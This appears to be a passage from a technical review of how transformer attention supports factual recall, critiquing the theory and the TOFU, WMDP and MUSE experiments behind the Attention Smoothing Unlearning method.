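Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, consider a stricter kind of memory. They ask how many complete inputs one attention layer can match with arbitrary labels, without any MLP layer. If the layer has $H$ heads of width $d_h$ and each input has $n$ positions, the layer can memorise at least

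$$H\,(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$$

examples. Twelve heads of width 64 reading 50 positions could therefore memorise at least 589. The formula subtracts 1 from the contribution of each head because attention weights must sum to 1, which leaves one fewer of them free to vary.

The proof adds one head at a time, each to handle a new batch of examples. A new head's settings could disturb the examples that earlier heads already handle. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid this with very large attention scores, which make the new head attend to a single position in each earlier example, so its other settings have almost no effect there. Solving a set of linear equations then gives value matrices that produce the label for every example.

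In this proof, saturated heads keep examples apart. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found such heads more often on memorised text, but that doesn't show that trained models use them for the same purpose. The result also depends on the input vectors being sufficiently independent, which the researchers who proved it checked on an image model. They note that assumptions of this type usually suit images better than language. Their definition of memorisation also differs from retrieving an associated item from a memory.

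### What temperature does to attention weights

For one head at one position in the text, let $s_j$ be the score of each position $j$ it can read. With an attention temperature $\tau$, the attention weights are

$$a_j(\tau) = \frac{\exp(s_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)} .$$

A temperature of 1 gives ordinary attention. Higher values shrink the gaps between scores, and as $\tau$ grows without limit, every position's share of attention approaches the same value. Attention temperature changes the vectors inside the network, so it can change which token scores highest. Sampling temperature, which users can often set, can't do this because it only divides the final token scores.

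The table shows what happens to four positions with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The last column gives how fast entropy is rising at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Entropy (nats) | Rise in entropy per unit of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2.3 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.31 | 0.04 |
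| No limit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

Zare Zade and colleagues derive how quickly these quantities change. If $\bar{s} = \sum_k a_k s_k$ is the average score, weighted by attention, then

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial \tau} = \frac{a_j\,(\bar{s} - s_j)}{\tau^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial \tau} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_a(s)}{\tau^3}$$

where $H$ is now the entropy and $\mathrm{Var}_a(s)$ is the variance of the scores, also weighted by attention. Positions with above-average scores lose attention, and positions with below-average scores gain it. At a temperature of 1, the average in the example is about 3.59, so only the first position loses. Entropy always rises unless the scores are all equal, because a variance can't be negative. The order of the positions never changes, however. The position with the highest score keeps the largest share at any finite temperature.

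The effect of temperature depends heavily on how many positions compete for attention. Suppose one position has a score of 10 and all the others have zero. With one competitor, a temperature of 2.3 leaves the leading position with 98.7 per cent of the attention. With 99 competitors, the same temperature cuts its share from 99.6 per cent to 44 per cent, and a temperature of 4 cuts it to 11 per cent. The same temperature can therefore affect a long prompt much more than a short one.

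Both derivatives hold for a head whose scores are otherwise fixed. If every layer uses the higher temperature, the first layer passes different vectors to the next, which changes the queries and keys there. A later head may then give the most weight to a different position, and its attention could become sharper.

Flattening affects the theoretical models very differently. It doesn't affect the transformer constructed by Jiang and colleagues, because its attention scores are zero. In the first of Nichani and colleagues' designs, which stores facts in the heads, the head for "France" would pass on a weaker signal and more noise. But "Paris" would still receive support from two heads, and other words from at most one, so it could remain the top answer until interference from the noise tokens overtook it. Mahdavi and colleagues' equations hold for particular attention weights, so changing the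 temperature would generally give wrong labels. These are inferences from the constructions, since none of the three papers proves a result about raising the temperature of a finished model.

### One pattern or an average

An older line of theory describes attention itself as an associative memory. A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores a set of patterns and moves from a partial or noisy version of one towards the complete pattern. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proposed a version whose update rule is

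$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns and $\xi$ is the current state. This has the same form as attention if the patterns act as keys and the state as a query. In an ordinary transformer, $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the head's internal vectors. An attention temperature changes it to $1/(\tau\sqrt{d})$. (This $\beta$ is a multiplier on the scores, not the constant score in Nichani and colleagues' designs.)

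With repeated updates, the state can settle near a single pattern, at an average of several similar patterns, or at an average of all the stored patterns. The outcome depends on $\beta$ and on how distinct the patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues measure distinctness by the separation $\Delta$, which is a pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. When the state starts close enough to a stored pattern, the upper limit on the retrieval error shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-\beta\Delta)$. If $\beta\Delta$ is 10, dividing $\beta$ by a temperature of 2.3 makes this factor about 285 times larger. The actual error may grow by less, because the formula only gives an upper limit, but flattening attention clearly shifts retrieval from a single pattern towards a blend.

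The stored patterns in this account are the vectors of the current prompt, not the facts in the model's weights. Attention retrieves a single pattern when it reads mostly from one position, such as "Tower", and an average when it mixes "Tower" with "is", "in" and "the". The theory therefore describes how flattening can spoil the input used to recall a fact, but it gives no reason to expect the stored facts to disappear.

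The match with a transformer is also incomplete. A transformer applies each attention layer once instead of repeating it until the state settles, although Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is usually enough for well-separated patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) limits the match to a single head whose projection matrices leave vectors unchanged. It also notes that the softmax prevents exact convergence, which makes sense because softmax always gives every position some weight.

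### A theorem about forgetting with fluency

Zare Zade and colleagues want a temperature at which a model loses facts but still writes grammatical sentences, so showing that flattening harms recall isn't enough. They argue that some intermediate temperature must do this, because a temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged and an unlimited temperature makes it incoherent. That doesn't follow, since facts and grammar might fail together. Their appendix offers a theorem to fill this gap, based on four assumptions.

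- **A1.** When the model is about to produce a factual token, most of its attention is on a few positions that carry the main evidence for that token. Replacing this pattern with uniform attention lowers the token's margin, which is its lead in score over any other token, by at least $m$.
- **A2.** A function token such as "is" depends on a broad mixture of positions, so its score changes only slightly as attention becomes flatter.
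- **A3.** Before smoothing, the factual token has a positive margin.
- **A4.** The model's vectors and scores change continuously with temperature.

According to the theorem, there is then a range of temperatures above 1 at which every factual token in the forget set has a probability below a threshold and the average loss on function tokens rises by no more than a chosen tolerance.

The formulas for attention weights and entropy are correct, but the proof of forgetting has a serious gap. According to Lemma 3, the factual token's margin eventually drops to $-m/2$ or lower. But A1 only guarantees that the margin falls by at least $m$, and A3 sets no upper limit on its starting value. If the margin starts at 5 and uniform attention lowers it by 1, it ends at 4, and the fact is still the top answer.

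The four positions in the temperature table can produce this case. Suppose the first position contributes 5.3 to the margin and the others, which also favour the right answer, contribute 3.6 each. Ordinary attention gives a margin of about 5, and uniform attention gives about 4. With only one competing token, the fact's probability falls from about 99.3 per cent to 98.2 per cent. Lemma 3 would require it to fall below 38 per cent.

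Repairing the lemma would require assuming that flattening lowers the margin by more than its starting value. Zare Zade and colleagues instead state that the margin becomes negative at high temperatures, which is what the lemma was supposed to prove, and then use continuity to find the point where it crosses zero.

The lemma also claims that the margin decreases as the temperature rises, while A1 compares only ordinary and uniform attention. Let $c_j$ be what position $j$ would add to the margin if it had all the attention. The formula for attention weights then gives

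$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \tau}\,(\text{margin}) = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_a(s, c)}{\tau^2} .$$

The attention-weighted covariance is positive when positions with higher scores also tend to support the fact more. If a position with a middling score supports the fact most, raising the temperature could at first give that position more attention and increase the margin.

Even if Lemma 3 held, its definition of forgetting could be weak. The threshold is $1/(1 + e^{m/2})$, so when $m$ is 1, a fact with a probability of nearly 38 per cent would count as forgotten. The threshold falls below 1 per cent only when $m$ exceeds about 9.2. Because the weights haven't changed, forgetting here can only mean suppression.

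### Why the two ranges may not meet

The proof of fluency has a different weakness. Lemma 4 shows that a function token's score changes very little if the temperature is close enough to 1, but this follows from continuity and is equally true of a factual token. The lemma doesn't use the part of A2 that is supposed to distinguish function tokens from factual ones. The range of temperatures it proves safe could end at 1.01, where the model probably hasn't forgotten anything.

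Lemma 5 is meant to show that a small change in the correct token's score means a small change in its loss. This is false as stated, because a competing token's score may rise. If the correct token's score stays at 3 while that of its only competitor rises from 0 to 2, the correct token's probability drops from 95 to 73 per cent. The mistake is easy to fix, since A4 implies that all the scores change only slightly near a temperature of 1. The repaired argument still does not show how far the safe range extends.

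The final step combines the two results. Let $\tau_F$ be the temperature above which every fact is forgotten, and $\tau_G$ the temperature below which every function token is safe. The theorem needs $\tau_F \le \tau_G$. Zare Zade and colleagues acknowledge in the proof that the two ranges overlap only under this condition, but they don't list it as an assumption in the theorem. They say that it reflects A1 to A3, yet those assumptions don't determine either temperature. All four assumptions could still hold if $\tau_F$ were 3 and $\tau_G$ were 1.2.

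The condition is also strict as written. The proof takes $\tau_F$ from the fact in the forget set that is hardest to forget and $\tau_G$ from the most sensitive function token, so one unusual example could leave the range empty. The theorem only limits the average loss on function tokens, so a proof might work with a less strict condition.

Finally, Lemma 3 treats the output of a single attention head as if it fed directly into the final token scores. In a real transformer, other heads and MLP layers also contribute to those scores, and later layers transform what each head adds. Smoothing every layer also changes the vectors that later heads read and copy, but the lemma holds these fixed. A model that uses several heads to recall a fact could still recall it even if one head's contribution became too weak to decide the answer alone.

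The theorem would hold for this simplified model if Zare Zade and colleagues also assumed that flattening eventually reverses every fact's lead and does so before it harms function tokens. But together these two assumptions amount to the hypothesis that the theorem was meant to support. Whether they are true of a trained language model depends on its margins, its prompts and how its layers interact, and only experiments can determine that.

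## Raising the attention temperature in an unchanged model

Zare Zade and colleagues raised the attention temperature in a trained model without changing its weights, then measured which words of a memorised answer became harder for the model to predict.

### Two hundred invented authors

The experiment uses facts about fictional authors from *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a dataset by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 make up 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. No earlier text mentions these authors, so a model can only learn about them from these pairs, and researchers know exactly what it has to forget. The usual forget sets contain 2, 10 or 20 authors.

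Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt to GPT-4, and supplied words for the book titles. In a trial run without these details, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model could have guessed many of these facts without remembering anything about the author.

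The next step is to train an existing language model on all the pairs. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) describes the standard procedure for Llama-2-7B as five passes through the data. Zare Zade and colleagues used a chat version of Llama-2-7B that Maini and colleagues had already trained this way.

This makes the experiment clean, but the knowledge it tests is unusual. The model learned each fact late in training, from a few repetitions of one question and answer, whereas facts about the Eiffel Tower would have appeared in many different sentences. Maini and colleagues warn that a model trained on one phrasing may give that phrasing an inflated probability, so TOFU also includes paraphrased answers. Zare Zade and colleagues scored the original wording, so their test can detect a loss of memorised wording as well as a loss of knowledge.

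### Scoring an answer token by token

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, marked the factual tokens. Its instructions were to list the words that give a full and exact answer on their own, such as proper nouns, technical terms, jobs and places. It also had to leave out words that only provide context, such as "father" when the question is about the father's job, and the author's name unless the question asked for it.

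One TOFU question asks for Chukwu Akabueze's date of birth, and the answer is "Chukwu Akabueze was born on September 26, 1965." Under these rules, only the date counts as factual. Leaving out the name makes sense because the model can copy it from the question.

The paper's formal definition of function tokens includes every answer token that isn't factual, so the group mixes grammatical words with ordinary vocabulary and copied words. In this example, it would include "born" and the author's name. Zare Zade and colleagues don't report any human check of GPT-4o's labels.

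Each answer was scored by joining it to its question and running the model over the whole text, with the attention temperature raised to the same value in every head of every layer. The loss at each position in the answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

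They also measured the entropy of the model's predictions (not of its attention), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Loss and entropy together can distinguish a model that is unsure from one that is confidently wrong, since the second would have high loss but low entropy. They averaged both measures separately for factual and function tokens at each temperature.

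Feeding in the correct answer keeps the comparison fair, because the model receives the same words at every temperature. It also makes the task easier, because the model has already received "September" when it predicts "26", and a mistake on one token can't cause a mistake on the next. A low loss on "was" therefore doesn't show that the flattened model could write the sentence unaided.

### Facts become harder to predict than grammar

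As the temperature rose, predictions became less certain for both kinds of token. The loss also rose, but much more steeply for factual tokens than for function tokens. (The paper later says that smoothing "reduces" the loss on factual tokens. This must be a slip, because it refers back to the experiment that found the opposite.) Zare Zade and colleagues conclude that recalling factual tokens depends on precise attention, while function tokens need it less.

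They also checked whether the flattened model still wrote coherent text. Starting from 1, they doubled the temperature until the text became gibberish, which almost always happened above 4. They then searched below that limit for temperatures that weakened recall but kept the text coherent. The usable range was often between 2 and 3, and they chose 2.3 for TOFU. They judged fluency by hand or with an automatic score, but the paper includes no fluency scores for the flattened model, so the evidence that it stays coherent is weaker than the evidence on loss.

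These results support part of what the theorem assumed. In this model, some temperatures seem to make facts much harder to predict on average while the text still makes sense. But the theorem covers every fact in the forget set, and an average can't rule out that some facts survived.

Flattening attention only suppresses memorised knowledge, however high the loss becomes, because it leaves the weights unchanged and can be reversed. In a poster about the method, Zare Zade and colleagues describe it as "weakening associations rather than destroying representations".

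Raising the temperature also changes every head's attention on every prompt, not just prompts about the forget set, so facts about the other authors and about real people would presumably suffer as well. Zare Zade and colleagues warn that smoothing outside the forget set could damage useful associations. Their token experiment covers only the forget set, so it doesn't show how far the damage extends.

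### The sensitive layers are early ones

Zare Zade and colleagues set the attention temperature to 3 in one of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers at a time. Loss rose clearly for layers 3 to 8. When they flattened several consecutive layers at once, the total loss grew, but the main rise still came from the same part of the network. Factual tokens had a much higher loss than function tokens whichever layers they flattened.

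Flattening attention in only layers 6, 7 and 8, over a range of temperatures, was enough to produce the same pattern as before, with loss and entropy rising much more sharply for factual tokens. A model trained to imitate this partly flattened model forgot almost as well as one trained to imitate the fully flattened version.

Zare Zade and colleagues say this matches earlier findings that shallow layers store most factual knowledge. But flattening changes what attention brings to each position and leaves the weights that hold the facts unchanged. The result shows that recall needs something that attention moves in layers 3 to 8. The facts could be stored in those layers, in later ones or in both.

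Layers 3 to 8 of 32 are a surprising location if flattening works by weakening the link between the subject and the answer. In the three-stage account of recall, attention extracts the attribute later, in the middle and upper layers. Layers 3 to 8 more likely help build the subject's vector.

The later layers may still matter, though. Extraction may involve many heads spread over many layers, so flattening one layer could leave enough of them working. Flattening a wide block should solve this problem, but a wide block can also include early layers. For example, a block of eight layers that ends at layer 12 begins at layer 5. If flattening the early layers is enough to stop recall, the test can't show what flattening only the later ones would do.

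A disturbance in an early layer also has more layers in which to grow. If that were the only cause, layers 1 and 2 would be the most sensitive, but the clear rise began at layer 3.

### Losing the name before the fact

The early location suggests a different explanation, in which flattening garbles the author's name before the model looks anything up. TOFU is especially vulnerable to this because GPT-4 was instructed to put the author's full name in each question, and an invented name such as "Chukwu Akabueze" usually takes several tokens. The vector at the last token can represent the whole name only if attention has carried information there from the earlier tokens.

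If the heads that do this became less selective, the vector at the end of the name would contain less of "Chukwu" and more of "What", "is" and the punctuation. Viewed as an associative memory, the later layers would receive a faint or mixed version of the input they learned to match with a date. They might retrieve nothing useful, or something about another author. Even a head that attended perfectly to the name would then have no date to extract.

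This would also explain why function tokens are affected less. The words "date of birth" are enough to predict "was born on", whoever the author is. If the explanation is right, the flattened model should often give the wrong date.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Early attention seemed to matter more for the subject's vector in most of the Qwen models that Choe and colleagues tested than in GPT-2 XL, which Geva and colleagues tested. None of these experiments used TOFU names or a raised temperature, so a garbled name is a plausible but untested explanation.

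One test would be to run the model normally, record the vector at the end of the name after layer 8, and insert it into the flattened run. If the correct date became likely again while the later layers were still flattened, the problem would have been in the name's vector. If the date stayed unlikely, flattening must also have harmed extraction or another process in the later layers.

Flattening could also do harm through heads that have no part in recall, such as any that attend mainly to the first token and copy little from it. At a higher temperature, these heads would start to copy from the rest of the prompt, and the added noise could raise the loss even if the heads that retrieve the fact still worked.

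### What a good guess can save

Loss should also rise more on factual tokens for a simpler reason. A model that can recall nothing about Chukwu Akabueze can still predict most of the sentence. It can copy the name from the question, and after "was" it can predict "born" from the topic. But it can't work out "September". If it assigns equal probability to all 12 months, its loss on that token is about 2.5, and if it does the same for the day of the month, its loss there is about 3.4.

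The model can therefore predict factual tokens only from memory, whereas it can also use grammar and the question to predict function tokens. Anything that interferes with memory should widen the gap between the two kinds of token, whether it acts on attention, on MLP layers or on the vectors that pass between them. The experiment therefore shows that flattening interferes with memorised answers, but not that memorised facts depend on attention more than on other parts of the network.

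A steep rise in loss on the date is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model trained on the other TOFU authors, but never on this one, would provide one. Maini and colleagues already use such models as the standard for successful unlearning. If the flattened model had a lower loss on the date than this baseline, it would still be using some of its memory. If it had a higher loss, flattening would have damaged more than the memory, since a model that never learned the date would guess it better.

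The same baseline would help to match tokens fairly. TOFU answers contain arbitrary wording as well as facts, and a model that has memorised an answer may predict "renowned" where "celebrated" would do equally well. The comparison should pair factual tokens with arbitrary wording tokens that the trained model predicts equally well and the baseline model equally badly. If flattening hurt both groups equally, it would be affecting memorised text in general, and the distinction between facts and grammar would matter less than it seems to.

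Researchers could test whether the effect is specific to attention by adding random noise to the MLP outputs instead of flattening attention. They would adjust the noise until the loss on function tokens rose by as much as it does at a temperature of 2.3. If the loss on factual tokens then rose as much as it does under flattening, the pattern would be weak evidence about attention. Zare Zade and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

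### How much language survives fixed attention

Older work gives some support to the idea that models can handle grammar without precise attention. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. They replaced each head's attention with its average pattern over many texts, so the pattern was the same for every input. The heads could still move information between positions, but they could no longer choose those positions based on the words.

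They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each of six tasks. With every head fixed, performance fell by only 8 per cent on average. The table shows the smaller RoBERTa model's scores on three tasks, where higher is better. The last task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Its scores are correlations, so they aren't comparable with the scores in the other two columns.

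| Attention | Parts of speech | Names of people, places and organisations | Acceptable sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Fixed at each head's average | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Heads switched off | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The model could label parts of speech as well as before, which fits the small rise in loss on function tokens. But its score for judging whether sentences are acceptable fell by about a third, so some grammatical knowledge is less robust.

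A fixed pattern also differs greatly from a flat one. In about 90 per cent of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40 per cent of heads put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. Complete flattening would remove this selectivity about position as well, so Hassid and colleagues' results don't show how much of a model's language ability would survive it. Their figure for the special tokens suggests that nearly idle heads could be common, at least in this type of model.

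The models did worse when they had to predict missing words, which is closer to what Llama does. Their loss on Wikipedia text rose by 1 to 1.5, from around 2. Hassid and colleagues suspect that the models were too specialised in this task to adapt to the change, because ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, got worse by only 0.44. The classifiers for the other tasks had also been trained on the altered vectors, so they could adjust to them. Llama got no such training when Zare Zade and colleagues raised its temperature. Hassid and colleagues didn't separate factual words from others or test recall, so their results bear only on the fluency half of the claim.

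### Flat attention or unfamiliar attention

A model may fail at a higher temperature because flat attention can't support the task, or because its weights were trained with sharper attention. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) includes a control for the second possibility, using in-context regression, in which a model receives examples of a mathematical function in its prompt and has to predict another value. The researchers flattened attention in trained models, then trained a new model with flatter attention from the start so that its weights could adapt. The new model still did badly on data unlike its training data, so the mismatch between training and testing temperatures couldn't explain the whole problem.

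The equivalent for TOFU would be to train a model on the 4,000 pairs at a temperature of 2.3 throughout. If it learned the answers well, flat attention would be compatible with recall, as some of the theoretical constructions suggest, and the damage in the original experiment would come from the sudden change in temperature. If it couldn't learn them, the case that recall needs sharp attention would be much stronger.

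Changing the temperature can also help. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds, as its title states, that the right setting can make a model more robust to unfamiliar data. But both studies concern information in the prompt, and neither measures how well a model recalls facts from its weights.

The effect of temperature also depends on the length of the text, as the formula for attention weights implies. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tests how well attention finds the right item in a table of cards. The best temperature for tables of 8 cards fails once there are 48, but a temperature that falls as the table grows works at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

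In TOFU, factual tokens often come near the end of an answer, as the date of birth does, so heads have more positions to attend to when the model predicts them. In the earlier example, where one position has a score of 10 and the rest have zero, a temperature of 2.3 would leave the leading position with 79 per cent of the attention if there were 20 others, but 66 per cent if there were 40. The difference is probably too small to explain a steep rise in loss, but a careful comparison would use factual and function tokens at similar positions.

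### Flattening word heads and meaning heads separately

The experiment raised the temperature in token heads and concept heads together, so the claim that flattening weakens both lexical-level and semantic-level associations needs a separate test. Feucht and colleagues have ranked both kinds of head in Llama-2-7B, and the TOFU model is a chat version of that model. Researchers could check that the rankings still hold in the TOFU model, then flatten only the top token heads, only the top concept heads, or the same number of random heads from the same layers.

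If flattening the token heads alone made the dates hard to predict, recall would seem to depend on the exact pieces of the name or the wording of the answer. If flattening the concept heads had the larger effect, the model would be relying more on a representation of the author as a whole. These heads were labelled for how they copy from a prompt, so the test would also show whether they help recall facts from the weights. It would work best with questions that describe an author without naming them. TOFU has at least one such question, which asks for the author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952.

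## Training a model to imitate its own flattened attention

Raising the attention temperature affects every prompt and is easy to undo. Zare Zade and colleagues instead use the flattened model as a training target, to get a model that loses only chosen facts and otherwise runs normally. Their method, Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another (the teacher).

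### Teacher and student

The two models start as copies of the same trained model. The forget-teacher has frozen weights and runs with a temperature above 1 in every attention head. The student runs at a temperature of 1, and training can change its weights. Both process a question from the forget set followed by its correct answer, and the forget loss compares their predictions at each of the $T$ positions in the answer:

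$$L_F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the student's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

The slope of that sum with respect to the student's score for a token is $q_t(v) - p_t(v)$, so training lowers the score of any token to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. Suppose the student initially gives "September" a probability of 0.95 in an author's date of birth, while the flattened teacher gives it 0.12 and each of the other months 0.08. The slope for "September" is 0.83. If the student gives "was" a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the slope is only 0.04. Most of the training signal comes from tokens that flattening made harder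 to predict, which in the frozen-model test were mainly factual ones.

Gradient ascent, the simplest forgetting method, has no such stopping point. It pushes down the correct token's score with a gradient of size $1 - q$, which grows as the token becomes less likely, and the model often ends up producing gibberish. In ASU, the gradient shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher, which is presumably what Zare Zade and colleagues mean by calling their objective "bounded".

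A second loss protects the retain set, where attention is not flattened. One variant of ASU, GD, uses the ordinary next-token loss on retained answers. The other, KL, keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's. The results below are for the KL variant unless stated otherwise. Training minimises $\lambda L_F$ plus the retain loss, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 for the invented authors in TOFU. The temperature is 2.3 for TOFU and 2.4 or 2.5 for the other tests with a reported temperature.

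### Changed weights, unchanged attention matrices

After training, the student runs at normal temperature without the teacher, so anything it has lost must be due to changes in its weights. But the training loss compares only outputs and doesn't require the student's attention to be flat. The student could match the teacher by attending less to the author's name, by responding differently to that name in its MLP layers, or by lowering the score of the right answer just before the output. In the last case, most of the process for retrieving the fact could still work.

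The test on hazardous knowledge uses WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Zare Zade and colleagues used documents on biology and cybersecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They trained the student to match the teacher's internal vectors at layer 7 instead of its outputs, and updated only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7.

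Every matrix that determines where a head reads or what it copies therefore stayed the same. The MLP layers learned to produce roughly the vectors that flattened attention would have produced. Flattening above layer 7 had no effect on this training, because the vectors at layer 7 don't depend on later layers. Training also didn't change the weights in those later layers, so any hazardous facts stored there remain.

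On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.3 to 32.1 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44.8 to 31.7 per cent. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point, from 58.5 to 57.5.

RMU, an earlier method that pushes a layer's vectors for hazardous text towards a fixed random direction, did about as well as ASU. It reached 31.2 per cent on biology, 28.2 on cybersecurity and 57.0 on MMLU. On Mistral-7B, the two methods were within three points of each other on all three tests. A random direction has nothing to do with token associations, so ASU's success is weak evidence that flattening removes something specific. It may be enough to disrupt the vectors in early layers, and flattening attention would be one of several ways to do that.

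The ASU experiments don't test whether the lost knowledge can be recovered, although *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* reports that a small number of examples can restore what an unlearned model has lost.

### Two composite scores

For TOFU, Zare Zade and colleagues summarise each result in two numbers, Model Utility (MU) and Forget Efficacy (FE). Both combine several measures of the model's answers:

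- $R$ is the word overlap with the correct answer.
- $P$ is the average probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer.
- $T$, the truth ratio, is the probability of false versions of the answer divided by that of a correct paraphrase.
- $C$ is the similarity in meaning between the model's answers before and after unlearning.
- $E$ is the share of answers that imply the correct one, as judged by a separate language model.
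- $H$ measures how varied the words are, so it is low for repetitive gibberish.

MU is the harmonic mean of $R$, $P$, $1 - T$ (or zero if that is negative), $C$, $E$ and $H$, each measured on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world. That makes 18 scores in all. FE uses the forget set:

$$\text{FE} = \frac{5}{\dfrac{1}{1-R} + \dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{\min(T,\,1/T)} + \dfrac{1}{1-E} + \dfrac{1}{H}}$$

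The third term is highest when the model assigns equal probability to true and false answers. (The paper's main text gives it as $1 - \min(T, 1/T)$, which would reward the opposite, but its appendix implies the version used here.) Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

A harmonic mean gives great weight to its lowest component. If a model refuses every question about retained authors, $E$ is zero for that set, so MU is zero no matter how well the model does elsewhere.

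### Twenty authors to forget

The hardest single task in TOFU is to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. The original model scores 75.85 for MU and 3.19 for FE. The table compares ASU with four other methods, and its last three columns show some of the measures used to calculate the two scores.

| Method | MU | FE | Probability of forgotten answers | Word variety on forget set | Retained answers implying the truth |
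|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | 73.27 | 78.16 | 13.17 | 76.57 | 55.00 |
| NPO (GD) | 56.58 | 73.04 | 11.94 | 54.37 | 60.67 |
| DPO (KL) | 0.00 | 74.44 | 54.16 | 100.00 | 0.33 |
| ME (KL) | 73.84 | 44.29 | 0.96 | 14.02 | 82.67 |
| IDK-AP | 74.24 | 61.27 | 69.49 | 97.76 | 60.33 |

NPO is a form of gradient ascent whose updates shrink as the forgotten answer becomes unlikely. DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I'm not sure" to the true answer. ME trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary. IDK-AP trains the model to refuse questions about forgotten authors and keep answering the rest.

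ASU has the best balance on the two main scores. A model trained with DPO forgets nearly as well but refuses questions about almost every author. One trained with IDK-AP refuses the right questions but still gives the answer it was meant to forget an average probability of about 69 per cent per token when someone feeds that answer in. ASU reduces this to 13 per cent, so it does more than teach the model to decline.

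ASU's lead over ME depends on how FE treats fluency. ME does better on all four measures of whether the answer is still there, but its output is extremely repetitive. Without the word-variety term, ME would score about 96 and ASU about 80. Rewarding fluency is reasonable, since gibberish is useless and can reveal that unlearning took place. But ASU's higher FE, 78 against 44, doesn't mean that it removes more of the fact.

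MU also hides some damage. After ASU, only 55 per cent of answers about retained authors implied the correct answer, a lower figure than for NPO. Even when the task was to forget just two authors, ASU scored 73 per cent on this measure and DPO 94, yet ASU had the higher MU, 77.13 against 75.63. ASU's MU was even higher than the original model's, because it made up for its losses on retained authors, partly through higher probabilities for the right answers about real authors and the world.

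One likely reason for these losses is that questions about forgotten and retained authors look alike. Training a model to be unsure of one invented author's birthplace may also make it unsure of other authors' birthplaces, and the retain loss may only partly prevent this.

Small differences between scores don't mean much. When Zare Zade and colleagues tried several temperatures on the task of forgetting ten authors, MU was 72.91 at 2.2 and 72.34 at 2.4, but their main result at 2.3 was 74.18. Results therefore seem to vary by a point or two for reasons other than temperature. Calculating FE from the detailed measures for ASU on the 20-author task also gives about 79.2, not the reported 78.16. The same calculation reproduces the published scores for NPO and ME, so the two sets of ASU figures may come from different runs.

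Within that margin, the method isn't very sensitive to its settings. As the temperature increased from 2.0 to 2.8, FE rose from 75.91 to 81.37 and MU fell from 73.88 to 71.31. At 3.0, FE dropped back to 75.71. When the teacher's attention was flattened only in layers 6 to 8, the student scored 70.89 for MU and 76.90 for FE on the 20-author task.

The TOFU results for ASU also lack a baseline model retrained without the data to be forgotten. That model would score below 100 for FE, because its answers would still share some words with the right ones, so an FE of 78 could be too low, too high or about right.

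In another test, the model received requests to forget successive groups of authors, up to 90 per cent of all authors over nine steps. ASU kept the average of MU and FE near 75, while several other methods collapsed. At each step, however, FE covered only the latest group, so facts removed in the first step could have returned by the ninth without affecting the score.

### News articles and books

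The MUSE benchmark does include a retrained model. It also measures membership leakage, which is how easily an outsider could tell from the model's probabilities that a passage was in the training data.

The test feeds passages to the model and looks at the tokens it finds least likely. A memorised passage contains few surprises. Let $A$ be the chance that a randomly chosen forget passage looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen passage it never saw. The leakage score is

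$$100 \times \frac{A - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

and should be zero after successful unlearning. A large negative score means the forget passages still look too familiar. A large positive score means they look too strange.

| Model | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge recall | Membership leakage | Knowledge of retained material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
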